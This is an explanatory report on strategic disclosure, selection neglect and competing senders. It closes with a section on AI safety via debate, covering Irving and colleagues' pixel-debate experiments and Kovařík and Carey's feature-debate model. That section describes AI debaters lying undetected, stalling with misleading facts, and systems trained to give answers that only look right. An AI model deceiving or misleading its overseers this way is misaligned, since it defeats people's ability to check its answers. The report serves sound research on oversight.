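The error shrinks when receivers make the same kind of decision repeatedly and soon find out the truth each time. Jin and colleagues therefore expect voluntary disclosure to work for qualities like the crunchiness of breakfast cereal, which buyers quickly discover, and to fail for the fat content of salad dressing or the cleanliness of a restaurant's kitchen, which customers may never learn. House and car buyers eventually learn what the seller left out, but they buy too rarely to get much practice. Experience in other markets won't help them if learning carries over as poorly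 as it did between Li and Schipper's two games.

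## When senders choose which true facts to show

A helmet company with a single score can only print it or hide it, but most senders have many facts and room for only a few. A newspaper prints some of the day's events, and a defense lawyer calls some of the possible witnesses. The receiver sees true evidence instead of a blank, so nothing obvious prompts her to ask what is missing. Selection neglect is the mistake of treating a chosen sample of true evidence as if it were random.

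### One positive result out of four

Suppose a new helmet design is good or bad with equal odds, and the company has run four crash tests. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the design is good and 0.4 if it is bad, independently of the others. Buyers know all this, but the advertisement has room for only one result.

A buyer who takes one positive result at face value reasons as if the company had run only one test. Her probability that the design is good rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4), or 60%.

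But the company can show a positive result whenever it has at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.4⁴, or 0.974, for a good design and 1 − 0.6⁴, or 0.870, for a bad one. A buyer who allows for this puts the probability of a good design at 0.974 / (0.974 + 0.870), or about 53%. The advertisement barely changes her estimate, because most companies with bad designs could have run the same one.

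About 8% of companies have no positive result and can only show a negative one or nothing. The buyer's estimate for these companies is 16%, so any company with a positive result gains by showing it. A company with one positive and three negative results gets an estimate of 53% by showing the positive one, although a buyer who saw all four would estimate 31%.

| Tests run | Bad designs with a positive result to show | Correct estimate after a positive result | Correct estimate otherwise | Expected loss, buyer who allows for selection | Expected loss, face-value buyer |
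|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 31% | 0.237 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 16% | 0.241 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 99% | 50% | 2% | 0.249 | 0.259 |

The expected loss is again the average squared error, counting a good design as 1 and a bad one as 0. A buyer who sees no evidence loses 0.25. With ten tests, the face-value buyer loses more, so she would be better off never seeing the advertisement.

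A buyer who accounts for selection learns slightly more when the company chooses which of two results to show than when it has only one. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) describe two opposing effects in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. Having more signals to choose from makes it easier for a sender to look good when the true state is bad, but it also makes a poor signal more revealing when one is shown. The second effect is slightly stronger with two tests, and the first is stronger with many.

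The buyer also needs to know how many results the advertisement could hold. If it had room for two of the four, two positive results would justify an estimate of 61%, compared with 69% if the buyer took them at face value. One positive result alone would justify only 31%, because the company would have shown a second if it had one.

A positive result loses its meaning here partly because no result can be better than positive. Suppose instead that each test gives a score, and the scores follow a bell curve centered on the design's true quality. The best of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the true quality, but it varies less than half as much as a single random score. A buyer who knows that the company ran 50 tests can subtract 2.25 standard deviations and learn more from the chosen score than from a random one. A buyer who takes the chosen score at face value overestimates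 the quality by that amount on average. As Farina and colleagues note, Di Tillio and colleagues (2021) worked out when a larger pool of evidence always helps a receiver who reasons correctly.

### When the receiver doesn't know how much data there was

Unraveling would return if the company had room for all its results and buyers knew how many there were, because buyers would assume any missing result was bad. Gao (2023), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, shows that this also holds for large datasets, but not when the receiver is unsure how much data the sender started with.

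Ignoring chance, suppose a good design passes exactly 60% of its tests and a bad one exactly 40%. A company that runs 150 tests on a bad design gets 60 passes and 90 failures. If it leaves out 50 of the failures, it shows 60 passes and 40 failures, the same as the complete record of a good design tested 100 times.

Buyers who know that the company ran 150 tests will notice the gap. Now suppose they know only that companies run either 100 or 150 tests, with equal odds, whatever the quality of the design. In equilibrium:

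| Design and number of tests | Record the company shows | Buyers' estimate that the design is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 150 tests | 90 passes, 60 failures | 100% |
| Good, 100 tests | 60 passes, 40 failures | 50% |
| Bad, 150 tests | 60 passes, 40 failures | 50% |
| Bad, 100 tests | 40 passes, 60 failures | 0% |

The company with a good design and 100 tests hides nothing, yet a skeptical buyer gives its design only a 50% chance of being good, because the company with a bad design and 150 tests can copy any record it might show. A buyer who took the results at face value would be almost certain that a design with 60 passes and 40 failures was good, and she would be wrong half the time.

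A sender with more data can mislead more because he can discard more of it. In this example, a company with a bad design and M results can imitate the complete record of a good design with two thirds as many results. A company with 100 results can imitate a record of only 67, which nobody would believe because no company ran so few tests.

Gao finds that the same pattern holds in general. Senders with a lot of data who are in a bad state gain at the expense of senders with good news but little data. The more uncertain the receiver is about how much data a sender has, the more senders can profitably imitate one another, and as her uncertainty vanishes she learns everything. Dye's model, where a manager has either one forecast or none, is a special case.

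The amount of data also matters when the sender decides which experiments to run. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) consider a sender who commits to one public experiment, and can then run more in private and report only the ones he likes. If the receiver knows that he can run at most three more, he can prove that he is hiding nothing by running three uninformative ones and reporting them all. If she doesn't know his limit, he can't prove this, however many he reports.

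Suppose a hospital orders no boxes of a drug if it thinks the probability that the drug is good is below 1/3, two boxes if the probability is from 1/3 to 2/3, and three if it is higher. A public trial leaves the probability at 1/2, so the hospital orders two. The company could now run a conclusive trial in private and publish it only if the drug turns out to be good. A hospital that drew no inference from silence would order three boxes of a good drug and still order two of a bad one. But if the hospital thinks that more than half of such companies could have run the extra trial, its estimate after silence should fall below 1/3, and it should order nothing. Companies with good drugs and no means of running another trial lose the most.

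Dai and colleagues prove that when the receiver is uncertain enough about the sender's capacity, and the public experiment leaves the sender something to gain from selective reporting, the sender can't do as well as if he could promise to run no more experiments. Their motivating example is drug trials, for which they cite DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who found that about 41% of 4,209 clinical trials required to report results did so within the one-year deadline.

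### People who average what they see

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people correct for selection when they know exactly how it works. In a lab at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and subjects earned money for estimating their average. Each subject first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers that agreed with her guess, adding others at random if fewer than three agreed. Subjects had to correctly answer questions about this rule before starting. A subject who had guessed "above" could therefore infer that every missing number was below 100, and so 70 on average.

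In one task, subjects saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. The four visible numbers average 130, but counting each missing number as 70 lowers the average to 110. The 74 subjects who had to work this out estimated 119 on average. Another 38 subjects, whose screens also showed 70 for each missing number, estimated 110.

Over eight such tasks, the average estimate fell about halfway between the correct answer and the plain average of the visible numbers, but few individuals' estimates did. Among the subjects who followed a consistent rule, 87% either got the answer exactly right or ignored the missing numbers completely. Jin and colleagues found a similar division in how people interpret silence.

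Enke then asked why people make this mistake. Most could do the calculation, since almost 80% gave the right answer when he asked directly for the average of numbers above or below 100. In another version, the computer randomly chose four of eight numbers to show, so subjects had no selection to correct for and only had to count each missing number as 100. Just as many ignored the missing numbers as before. A hint on the screen to pay attention to the numbers not shown cut the average error from 0.50 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means ignoring them completely. Many subjects, then, did not think of the missing numbers. The error that remained after the hint suggests that some also struggled with the reasoning.

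Feedback did not help a separate group, which learned the true average after each of six practice tasks but later made errors as large as everyone else's. Six tasks is not much practice, and the lesson was harder to learn than in the Harvard experiment, where guessing lower after a blank was always an improvement. In Bonn, subjects who had first guessed "above" ended up too high and those who had first guessed "below" ended up too low, so no single adjustment would have fixed both errors.

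### Choosing balls from an urn

In Bonn, a computer selected what to show by a published rule. Farina and colleagues studied selection by people who stood to gain from it, with 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and contained balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls were A's and 10% were D's, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to the receiver, who estimated the probability that the urn was red. The sender earned more when the receiver's estimate was higher, whatever the urn's color.

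The experimenters varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many he had to choose from (exactly that many, 10, or 50). Both players knew these numbers. Subjects kept their roles for 30 rounds with changing partners, and after each round they saw the color, all the sender's balls, and the receiver's guess. The results come from the last 15 rounds.

A sender with one ball showed it 66% of the time and otherwise left a blank, while a sender with 10 or 50 almost always showed one, usually his best. Receivers partly adjusted for this selection. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 82% when the sender had only one ball, which is correct if the A is taken at face value, and at 64% when he had 50. If every sender had shown his best ball, the right answer with 50 balls would have been 50%, because almost any sender can find one A among 50.

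The next table shows how much receivers learned, measured by the correlation between the urn's color and an estimate of it. A correlation of 0 means the estimate carries no information about the color, and 1 means it tracks the color perfectly.

| Balls shown, out of balls available | Theory | A perfect reasoner facing the actual senders | Actual receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
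| 1 of 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 1 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 3 of 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

Letting the sender show three balls instead of one helped receivers a lot when he had 10 to choose from, but not when he had 50, because anyone with 50 balls can find three good ones. Increasing the number of available balls from 3 to 50 reduced how much receivers learned from 0.59 to 0.15.

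When senders had 50 balls, they revealed far more than the theory predicts because a minority of them would not mislead. These senders showed their best balls when the urn was red, but often showed their worst when it was yellow. In the version where senders showed three of their 50 balls, this group made up 17% of senders and earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. The correlations for large samples may therefore overstate how much senders with fewer scruples or more at stake, such as companies, would reveal.

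Receivers overestimated the chance of a red urn in every version. When the sender could hide evidence only by leaving a blank, receivers' estimates after a blank were 10 to 15 percentage points too high. When the sender could choose which balls to show, their estimates were about 5 points too high in the version with three of 10 balls and 10 to 12 points too high in the others. The two mistakes are similar in size, but receivers saw a blank in only about a third of rounds when the sender could not choose among balls, and saw selected balls in nearly every round when the sender could. Farina and colleagues show that a single assumption can account for both mistakes, namely that some receivers infer nothing from a blank and also treat selected balls as random.

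These errors persisted through 15 rounds of feedback. The Harvard receivers were also still guessing too high at that stage, so a longer session might have reduced the errors. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, a theory of two opposed advocates, Cao and Sun (2026) interpret such experiments as evidence that people are skeptical, but not skeptical enough.

Receivers also miss connections between facts. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more bad news. They expected receivers to become suspicious of anyone who disclosed only one of the two, but receivers did not become more skeptical.

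### Vague and complicated messages

A sender can also select what to reveal by choosing how precise to be. Suppose the company with four crash tests now has room to print all the results. It has one positive result and three negative ones, and prints "at least one positive result." A buyer who takes this literally considers every company for which it is true and estimates 53%. A skeptical buyer takes it to mean exactly one, as with Grossman's boxed apples, and estimates 31%. The 53% estimate was correct when the advertisement had room for only one result, but it is wrong here because the company could have said more.

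People find vague statements hard to read skeptically, as Li and Schipper's buyers and the Berlin subjects showed. In the experiment by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others used vague messages. Receivers did better in games where the senders' incentives contained no cycle. A cycle exists if, for example, a sender in state A wants to pass for B, one in B for C, and one in C for A. A skeptical receiver then has no worst state to assume. Farina and colleagues list another laboratory study of vague disclosure, by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), among the experiments in which senders hide more than theory predicts.

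A message can include every fact and still be hard to understand. A company with four results, three of them negative, could print them all in a dense table of technical measurements, and few buyers would work out that three were negative. Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) studied needlessly complex disclosure in an experiment.

Complexity can also distract people from what is missing. Enke ran two versions of his task in which every number below 100 was a 70, so a subject who had guessed "above" always knew that the missing numbers were 70s. In the simple version every number above 100 was 130, while the complex version used six different numbers above 100, such as 104 and 136. The missing numbers were equally easy to fill in, but subjects in the complex version neglected them more, by about a quarter of the distance between the correct answer and complete neglect. They also took longer over the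 task, so laziness doesn't explain the neglect. Apparently the arithmetic on the visible numbers left them less attention for the missing ones.

### Missing an omission and misjudging a fact

A receiver makes an omission error when she fails to notice that something is missing, and a weighing error when she misjudges the weight of what she sees. Suppose a buyer believes that a good design passes a crash test 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, when the true figures are 60% and 40%. She sees one positive result from a company that ran four tests and could show only one.

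| | Allows for selection | Ignores selection |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the result correctly | 53% | 60% |
| Overrates the result | 74% | 90% |

Allowing for selection lowers the overrating buyer's estimate but leaves it far too high. An observer who saw only her 74% estimate might conclude that she had neglected selection, even though she had allowed for it perfectly.

Experiments can separate the two errors by showing people everything. Enke's subjects gave nearly correct estimates when all six values were on the screen, so their error was in handling omitted values. But in the urn experiment, receivers who saw the only ball a sender had still guessed about 5 points too high, so part of their error with selected balls may have come from how they weighed the evidence.

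An error in weighing evidence can also be harmless until the evidence is selected. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He 2018) models hiring managers who believe in the gambler's facacy and so expect a strong candidate to follow a weak one. They stop interviewing once they find someone good, so their records contain runs of weak candidates but no runs of strong ones. When a strong candidate follows a weak one, they think a strong one was due, but when another weak one follows, they take it as strong evidence that the whole pool is poor, so over time they become too pessimistic. Managers without the fallacy learn the truth from the same records, and managers with it would do so if they could also see the candidates they never interviewed.

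The two errors need different remedies. Suppose the company in the crash-test example has one positive and three negative results, and someone else publishes all four. The buyer who only ignored selection moves from 60% to 31%, which is correct. The buyer who overrates each test moves from 90% to 1%, which is still 30 points off even though she now has all the evidence.

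## What an opposing sender repairs

In the crash-test example, the buyer whose only mistake was ignoring selection reached the right estimate once someone else published all four results. A rival manufacturer would have a motive to publish them. Trials rely on the same motive, since each side wants to call the witnesses the other would rather leave out. An opponent might therefore make up for a receiver's lack of skepticism.

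Milgrom and Roberts found that competition among interested parties can reduce or eliminate a decisionmaker's need for sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or, less obviously, when she is trying to advance their welfare. In other settings, she needs both competition and sophisticated skepticism.

### Why some party always objects

Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize the condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: if in each state some sender wants that state known, every equilibrium reveals it. For a naive receiver, this means that for every wrong decision a she might be led to, some party who can prove the state must prefer a* to a, where a* is the decision she would make if she knew the state.

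To see why this is enough, suppose she settled on a wrong decision. The party who prefers a* could show his proof, and she would read it correctly and switch to a*. He would be better off, so the wrong decision could not have been an equilibrium. This holds whatever she infers from silence, even if she infers nothing.

Two parties who want to move one number in opposite directions always meet the condition, because a wrong number is either too high for one of them or too low for the other. The condition also holds, for a different reason, when the decisionmaker cares about the parties. Suppose an arbitrator wants the settlement that gives two business partners the highest combined payoff. Any other settlement gives them a lower total, so at least one partner is worse off and will show the arbitrator the information she is missing.

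In the helmet model, suppose the company wants a high estimate, a rival wants a low one, and both have the certificate. The buyer is wholly naive and estimates 0.5 if nobody shows her anything. The company shows the certificate when θ is above 0.5, and the rival shows it when θ is below 0.5. She therefore decides correctly at every θ, and her expected loss falls from 0.042 with the company alone to zero. The rival also corrects vague claims. If a helmet scored 0.62 and the company prints "at least 0.6", she estimates 0.8, so the rival publishes the exact score.

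The buyer also needs to know less than a skeptical buyer facing one sender does. She doesn't have to know which sender wants a high estimate. If she has never heard that sunlight weakens some plastics, a rival who knows this will tell her.

Both senders must still have the evidence and find it worth showing. Suppose showing the certificate lowers either sender's payoff by 0.1. Neither will show it to move the receiver's estimate by less than that, so scores between 0.4 and 0.6 stay hidden. Her estimate is still never off by more than 0.1, and her expected loss is only 0.0007. Missing evidence increases her loss more. If the rival has the certificate only half the time, half of the original loss remains.

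Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) reached a similar conclusion about trials in which evidence is costly to produce. As Cao and Sun describe the model, the jury treats the evidence it sees as a random sample, but when both litigants produce evidence, it still reaches the decision it would reach with full information. The jury has no protection against a litigant whose opponent produces nothing.

### Rivals who don't argue about the same fact

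Competition in a market often lacks this kind of opposition. Suppose two companies sell helmets, each can print only its own score, and a naive buyer takes the helmet she thinks is better. Each company leaves its box blank if its score is below 0.5. A quarter of the time both boxes are blank, and the buyer thinks both helmets are worth 0.5 when they average 0.25. In those cases she picks the worse helmet half the time. The companies are rivals, but neither can prove anything about the other's helmet. If each could publish the other's score, one company would want each helmet to look good and the other would want it to look bad, so she would learn both scores.

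In *Competitive pricing and quality disclosure to cursed consumers* (Ispano and Schwardmann, 2016), competing firms set prices and decide whether to disclose quality. Neither competition nor sophisticated consumers necessarily protect the cursed ones. Firms exploit cursed consumers when products differ in quality, many consumers are sophisticated, and quality is likely to be high. Campaigns to educate consumers may encourage exploitation. Mandatory disclosure restores efficiency in the model but shifts gains from consumers to firms.

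In an auction experiment, Penczynski and Zhang (2017) found that sellers disclosed more when they competed with other sellers. Buyers still did not lower their bids to account for what sellers withheld, even though an omission is easier to notice when a competing seller discloses the same kind of information. However, competition for a sale is a weaker test of Milgrom and Roberts's result than a contest in which one side gains by exposing what the other hides.

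### Mistakes that no sender can correct

An opposing sender can supply a missing fact but can't make the receiver interpret it correctly. Suppose the buyer reads every certificate as 0.2 too high, up to a maximum of 1, so a score of 0.4 looks like 0.6. With no certificate, she still estimates 0.5.

The company now gains by showing any score above 0.3, and the rival by showing any score below it. One of them always shows the certificate, and her estimate is 0.2 too high, except near the top, where the cap at 1 makes the error smaller. At a score of 0.4, the rival would much prefer to keep the certificate hidden, but he can't stop the company from showing it. He also can't correct her estimate, because his only proof is the certificate she has just misread.

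| Buyer's expected loss | Company alone | Company and opposing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Reads certificates correctly | 0.042 | 0 |
| Reads certificates 0.2 too high | 0.062 | 0.035 |

The rival helps in both rows because he shows the low scores that the company would hide. The remaining 0.035 comes entirely from the weighing error, and a third or fourth sender with the same certificate would not reduce it.

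The rival could do better if he had further evidence that she would interpret correctly, such as the laboratory's own guide to what its scores mean. Part of her error would then come from not having seen the guide, and he could fix that by showing it to her. If she misreads the guide as well, he has no other evidence to show her.

### When the senders can prove very little

So far both senders could prove the state outright. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) examines how much of this ability is necessary in advertising, lobbying, trials, political debates and contests for control of companies, and shows that full revelation is possible in equilibrium even when the parties can prove very little. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995), the parties speak in turn, and the decisionmaker may know almost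 nothing about their preferences or strategies. If she knows only that their preferences conflict, she needs surprisingly little proof, because someone always has an incentive to correct a mistaken inference.

A simple rule for the five-grade helmet shows how this can work. Suppose nobody can prove which grade a helmet has, but anyone who knows the grade can disprove any single wrong one. The company names a grade first. The buyer accepts it unless the rival disproves it, in which case she accepts whatever grade the rival names.

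If the helmet has grade 3 and the company claims 5, the rival disproves the claim and names grade 1. If the company claims 3, the rival can't disprove it, so the company does best by telling the truth. With a grade 1 helmet, the company ends up with grade 1 whatever it says. The buyer always identifies the correct grade, although proving grade 3 directly would require disproving the other four.

The receiver doesn't need to know who wants the high grade. If the first speaker lies, the decision goes to someone who wants the opposite, so the rule works equally well whichever sender speaks first.

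The rule also mostly works when some evidence is missing. Suppose the rival lacks the evidence to disprove a false claim one time in five. A company that falsely claims grade 5 then gets 5 one time in five and 1 otherwise, or 1.8 on average. Companies with grade 2 or better do better by telling the truth, so only those with grade 1 helmets lie. One in five of these lies goes undetected, and the buyer then pays the top price for the worst helmet.

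### How to divide attention between two advocates

How prominently each side appears matters a lot when each has many pieces of evidence that differ by chance, but not when there is a single certificate, because one exact number settles the question. Cao and Sun study the case with many pieces of evidence and a receiver who averages what she sees. In their running example, a panel presents studies of a policy's effect. Two research organizations own the studies, one favoring a high assessment and the other a low one. Each can withhold its own studies but can't alter them.

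The panel can't force anyone to publish. It can only decide in advance how much exposure (prominence in the display) to give each side. Every study has a slot with a fixed weight. If the owner withholds the study, its slot stays empty and the weight is lost. The audience averages the published results and ignores the empty slots. A default value also enters the average, but its weight is negligible when there are many studies.

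Suppose each side owns 100 studies, and a study finds an effect of 9 with probability 1/5 and 4 with probability 4/5. The average of all the evidence is 5. Each side has about 20 nines and 80 fours. A published result above the current average raises it and one below lowers it, so the side that wants a high number publishes its 20 nines and the other side publishes its 80 fours. The average of these 100 results is

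(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5

The audience gets the right answer even though each side hid every result inconvenient to it and the side favoring a high assessment published only a quarter as many studies as the other.

Now suppose each side moves the weight of its withheld studies to the ones it publishes. Nines then fill half the display and fours the other half, so the average is 6.5. In the first arrangement, the rarity of nines limited their influence. If nines were twice as common, the true average and the first arrangement's average would both be 6, but the second arrangement's would still be 6.5. Cao and Sun prove that when both sides draw on the same evidence, this kind of reallocation makes the audience's decision depend only on the most extreme possible values and on how the panel divides exposure. On average, the audience then does no better than if it had ignored the display and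 relied on its prior beliefs.

A moderator who tries to be fair by showing equal numbers of nines and fours makes the same mistake. Cao and Sun cite a related finding by Mohseni and colleagues (2022) that journalists can mislead readers by balancing reports on either side of a fixed neutral point.

Equal exposure works in the first arrangement because the total distance of the values above the mean always equals the total distance of those below it, however lopsided the distribution. At the true mean, one side's evidence therefore pulls the average up as much as the other's pulls it down. Neither side has to know the true mean, only whether a result lies above or below the average that the two of them produce. Cao and Sun show that for any two pools of evidence, all equilibria lead to the same decision if both sides know what is in the pools.

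The balance depends on both sides drawing on the same kind of evidence. Suppose the side favoring a high number still has nines and fours, but the other side's studies find 4 or 6 with equal probability, which also averages 5. The first side's favorable results are rarer but much more extreme, so equal exposure produces an average of about 5.4. To get 5, the panel would have to give the first side only 38% of the exposure. The right share generally depends on the true state, which the panel doesn't know when it divides the exposure, so one fixed division may not be right in every state.

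Giving one side more exposure also changes what both sides publish. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a true mean of 0.5. With equal exposure, each side publishes half its studies. If the side that wants a high number gets 80% of the exposure, the average rises to 0.67. That side then publishes only its top third, because any result below 0.67 would lower the average, while its opponent publishes two thirds of its studies. An observer who counted publications might conclude that the panel had favored the side with less exposure.

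Even when the average is right in large samples, it is less precise than the average of all the evidence. In the example with nines and fours, its variance is 36% higher by Cao and Sun's formula. With 200 studies, two opposing advocates therefore tell the audience about as much as full disclosure of 147 studies would.

The result depends on rules that a real institution might find hard to enforce. If an organization could replace a disappointing study with a new one, or split one good study into three entries, the game would be different. Cao and Sun also acknowledge that an audience that ignores selection entirely is an extreme case.

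### When a second sender makes the first disclose less

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that a sophisticated receiver, one who reasons correctly, can be worse off with a second sender. Each sender may have no evidence, as in Dye's model, and the senders' pieces of evidence are independent conditional on the state.

If disclosing and concealing are both free, a second sender has no effect on what the first discloses. Each sender wants his own message to leave the receiver with the most favorable estimate, whatever she hears next. The receiver gains because she now has two sources, and each discloses as much as he would alone.

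Costs change this through what Kartik and colleagues call "information validates the prior". An informed person expects further evidence to move other people's estimates toward his own, on average. Suppose a company is just willing to pay to print its score. The score must be better than buyers would assume after silence, or paying would not be worthwhile. If buyers will hear from another source anyway, the company expects their estimate to rise toward the truth even if it says nothing. It then gains less by paying, so it stays silent.

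Suppose printing a score costs 0.1. Without another source of scores, companies scoring below 0.2 leave their boxes blank, and buyers estimate their scores at 0.1. Then a magazine starts publishing the true scores of half of all helmets, chosen at random. A company with a score of 0.2 can now stay silent and hope the magazine publishes its score for free, so the threshold for printing rises to 0.4. The magazine therefore leaves buyers less informed overall, and their expected loss rises from 0.0007 to 0.0027.

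The effect reverses when concealing information, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million fine that the US road-safety regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. A sender who risks a fine to hide something must expect the receiver's estimate to be more favorable to him if he stays silent than if he discloses the truth. A second source pulls that estimate down toward the truth, which makes hiding less attractive. Each sender then discloses more because of the other, and the receiver always gains.

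When disclosure is costly, Kartik and colleagues find that a second sender can leave the receiver worse off even if the two senders want opposite things. An opposing rival in the helmet market can also leave buyers worse off, by a slightly different route. Suppose printing still costs the company 0.1, and the rival has the company's score nine times in ten and can publish it for free. He publishes only scores that buyers would otherwise overrate. When neither publishes the score, buyers take the rival's silence as a good sign, so a blank box earns the company 0.32 instead of the 0.1 it would earn without the rival. The company then prints only scores above 0.42.

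| Buyers' expected loss when printing costs the company 0.1 | Company alone | With the opposing rival |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers sophisticated | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| All buyers naive | 0.042 | 0.0045 |

The rival removes about nine tenths of the naive buyers' loss, and most of the rest comes from the one time in ten when he doesn't have the score. He doubles the sophisticated buyers' loss, but that loss was tiny without him.

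## AI debate as a disclosure game with two senders

The rival in the helmet market publishes bad scores because he happens to profit from them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed setting up such a rival on purpose. The paper was concerned with questions that an AI system may be able to answer but people can't check, such as whether a very long proof contains a mistake. People who reward a system for answers that look right to them may train it to produce answers that only look right. In AI debate, a second system earns a reward for showing what is wrong with the first system's answers.

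A simple debate has four steps:

1. Two systems receive the same question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.
4. Whatever one system gains, the other loses, and training adjusts both to win more often.

After training, the system can simply answer questions, and nobody has to run a debate over each answer.

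### What the claim asks of the opponent and of the judge

The honesty claim is that arguing for the true answer is the best strategy in such a debate. Irving and colleagues base it on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If the premise holds, they hope that both systems will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium, and that training will come close to such an equilibrium.

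"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AI systems advise a judge on where to go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has seen only one of many possible lines of argument, but each system had a reason to pick its strongest reply, so she can infer that the replies they left out were weaker.

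The reward gives the opponent a reason to find the flaw in a false answer and present it, but the opponent may not be able to. Irving and colleagues point out that a much stronger system might tell lies that its opponent can't refute, and they suggest training one model against itself so that the two debaters are evenly matched.

The judge has to recognize a good refutation, but people often judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. She also has to draw the right conclusion when no refutation comes. Irving and colleagues built a game for human players in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel. If one claims that a pixel is green and the other knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't reveal it, the judge should conclude that the claim is true.

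In a debate, the judge hears from an opponent who can supply missing facts, but she still has to interpret the opponent's silence, just as a skeptical buyer interprets a blank box. Irving and colleagues tried this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play.

### A debate in which nobody can lie

The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" is a pure disclosure game. Two AI debaters see an image of a handwritten digit. One argues for the true digit and the other for a wrong one that it must name in advance. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge who can't otherwise see the image. They can choose which pixels to reveal but can't alter them.

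The judge is a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few randomly chosen pixels, so it takes the debaters' pixels at face value, without allowing for how they were selected. It still did better with pixels the debaters chose than with random ones. Given six random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was hard for the honest debater, because Irving and colleagues tried all nine possible lies on each image and counted the liar as the winner if any of them worked.

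In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for instance, was easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think the likely cause was a rule that allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink on them. An 8 has ink in places where a 5 has none, but the honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot. An opponent can't correct an omission if the rules prevent them from revealing the missing evidence.

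The experiment tested the debate game without training the debaters. They chose each pixel by simulating thousands of possible continuations with full access to the judge, so they probably played closer to optimally than systems that have to learn from wins and losses would.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned this kind of game into a general model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The debate goes like this:

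1. Both debaters see every feature, and each states an answer at the same time as the other.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each until each has revealed N. Chance decides who starts.
3. The judge begins with a correct prior over possible worlds and updates it on the revealed features to reach a final estimate.
4. Each debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and that estimate.

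Kovařík and Carey consider only true claims, because a debater never gains by lying if the opponent can point out a false claim and the judge can test it and punish the liar. They also state explicitly that the judge updates as if the debaters had not selected the features strategically. In this report's terms, she is a naive receiver who weighs each piece of evidence perfectly.

The scoring rewards a debater for matching the judge's final estimate, whether or not that estimate is true. So a feature debate finds the truth only if optimal play by both sides leads the judge to it.

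The judge is guaranteed to reach the right answer if it depends on no more than N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal. Either debater can then reveal all the relevant features, whatever the other does. With N + 1 relevant features, the guarantee disappears, and the judge's error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose a helmet counts as safe only if it meets five standards, and one helmet in ten meets any given standard, independently of the others. This helmet meets all five, but each debater can reveal only four of its features. The debater arguing that it is safe reveals four passes, and the other reveals irrelevant facts. The judge knows that one helmet in ten meets the fifth standard, so she estimates a 10% chance that this helmet is safe, when the correct answer is 100%. Her error would be even closer to 100 percentage points if the standards were harder to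 meet.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side has to prove every condition, while the other only has to avoid helping. But the unfairness here arises because the judge takes what the debaters disclose at face value. The debater arguing that the helmet is unsafe could have won by revealing one failed standard, so a judge who asked why it didn't would conclude that the helmet had failed none.

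Even a skeptical judge can't answer every question. Suppose the question is whether the helmet meets an odd number of standards, with each equally likely to be met or not. A judge who takes disclosures at face value stays at 50% until the last standard is revealed. If there are nine standards and eight turns, the two debaters can't reveal them all, so a skeptical judge can't infer anything from a debater's failure to do so.

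On other questions, the false side can stall. It might reveal that the factory recalled some helmets last year. The judge's estimate drops, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that the recall covered a different model. If it takes three features to explain the recall away, the honest debater needs three turns to answer one misleading fact.

On some questions, the judge is confident after every turn but keeps changing her mind, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest using this as a warning sign. If a different speaking order would change her final estimate a lot, the debate's outcome is probably far from the truth, because the error can be at least half the size of that change.

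They also have a more encouraging result for debates in which each turn reveals only part of a feature. If each feature matters at most half as much as the one before it, the error shrinks as the debate gets longer. The error is at most a sixteenth of its possible range after 16 rounds, and below a thousandth after 100.

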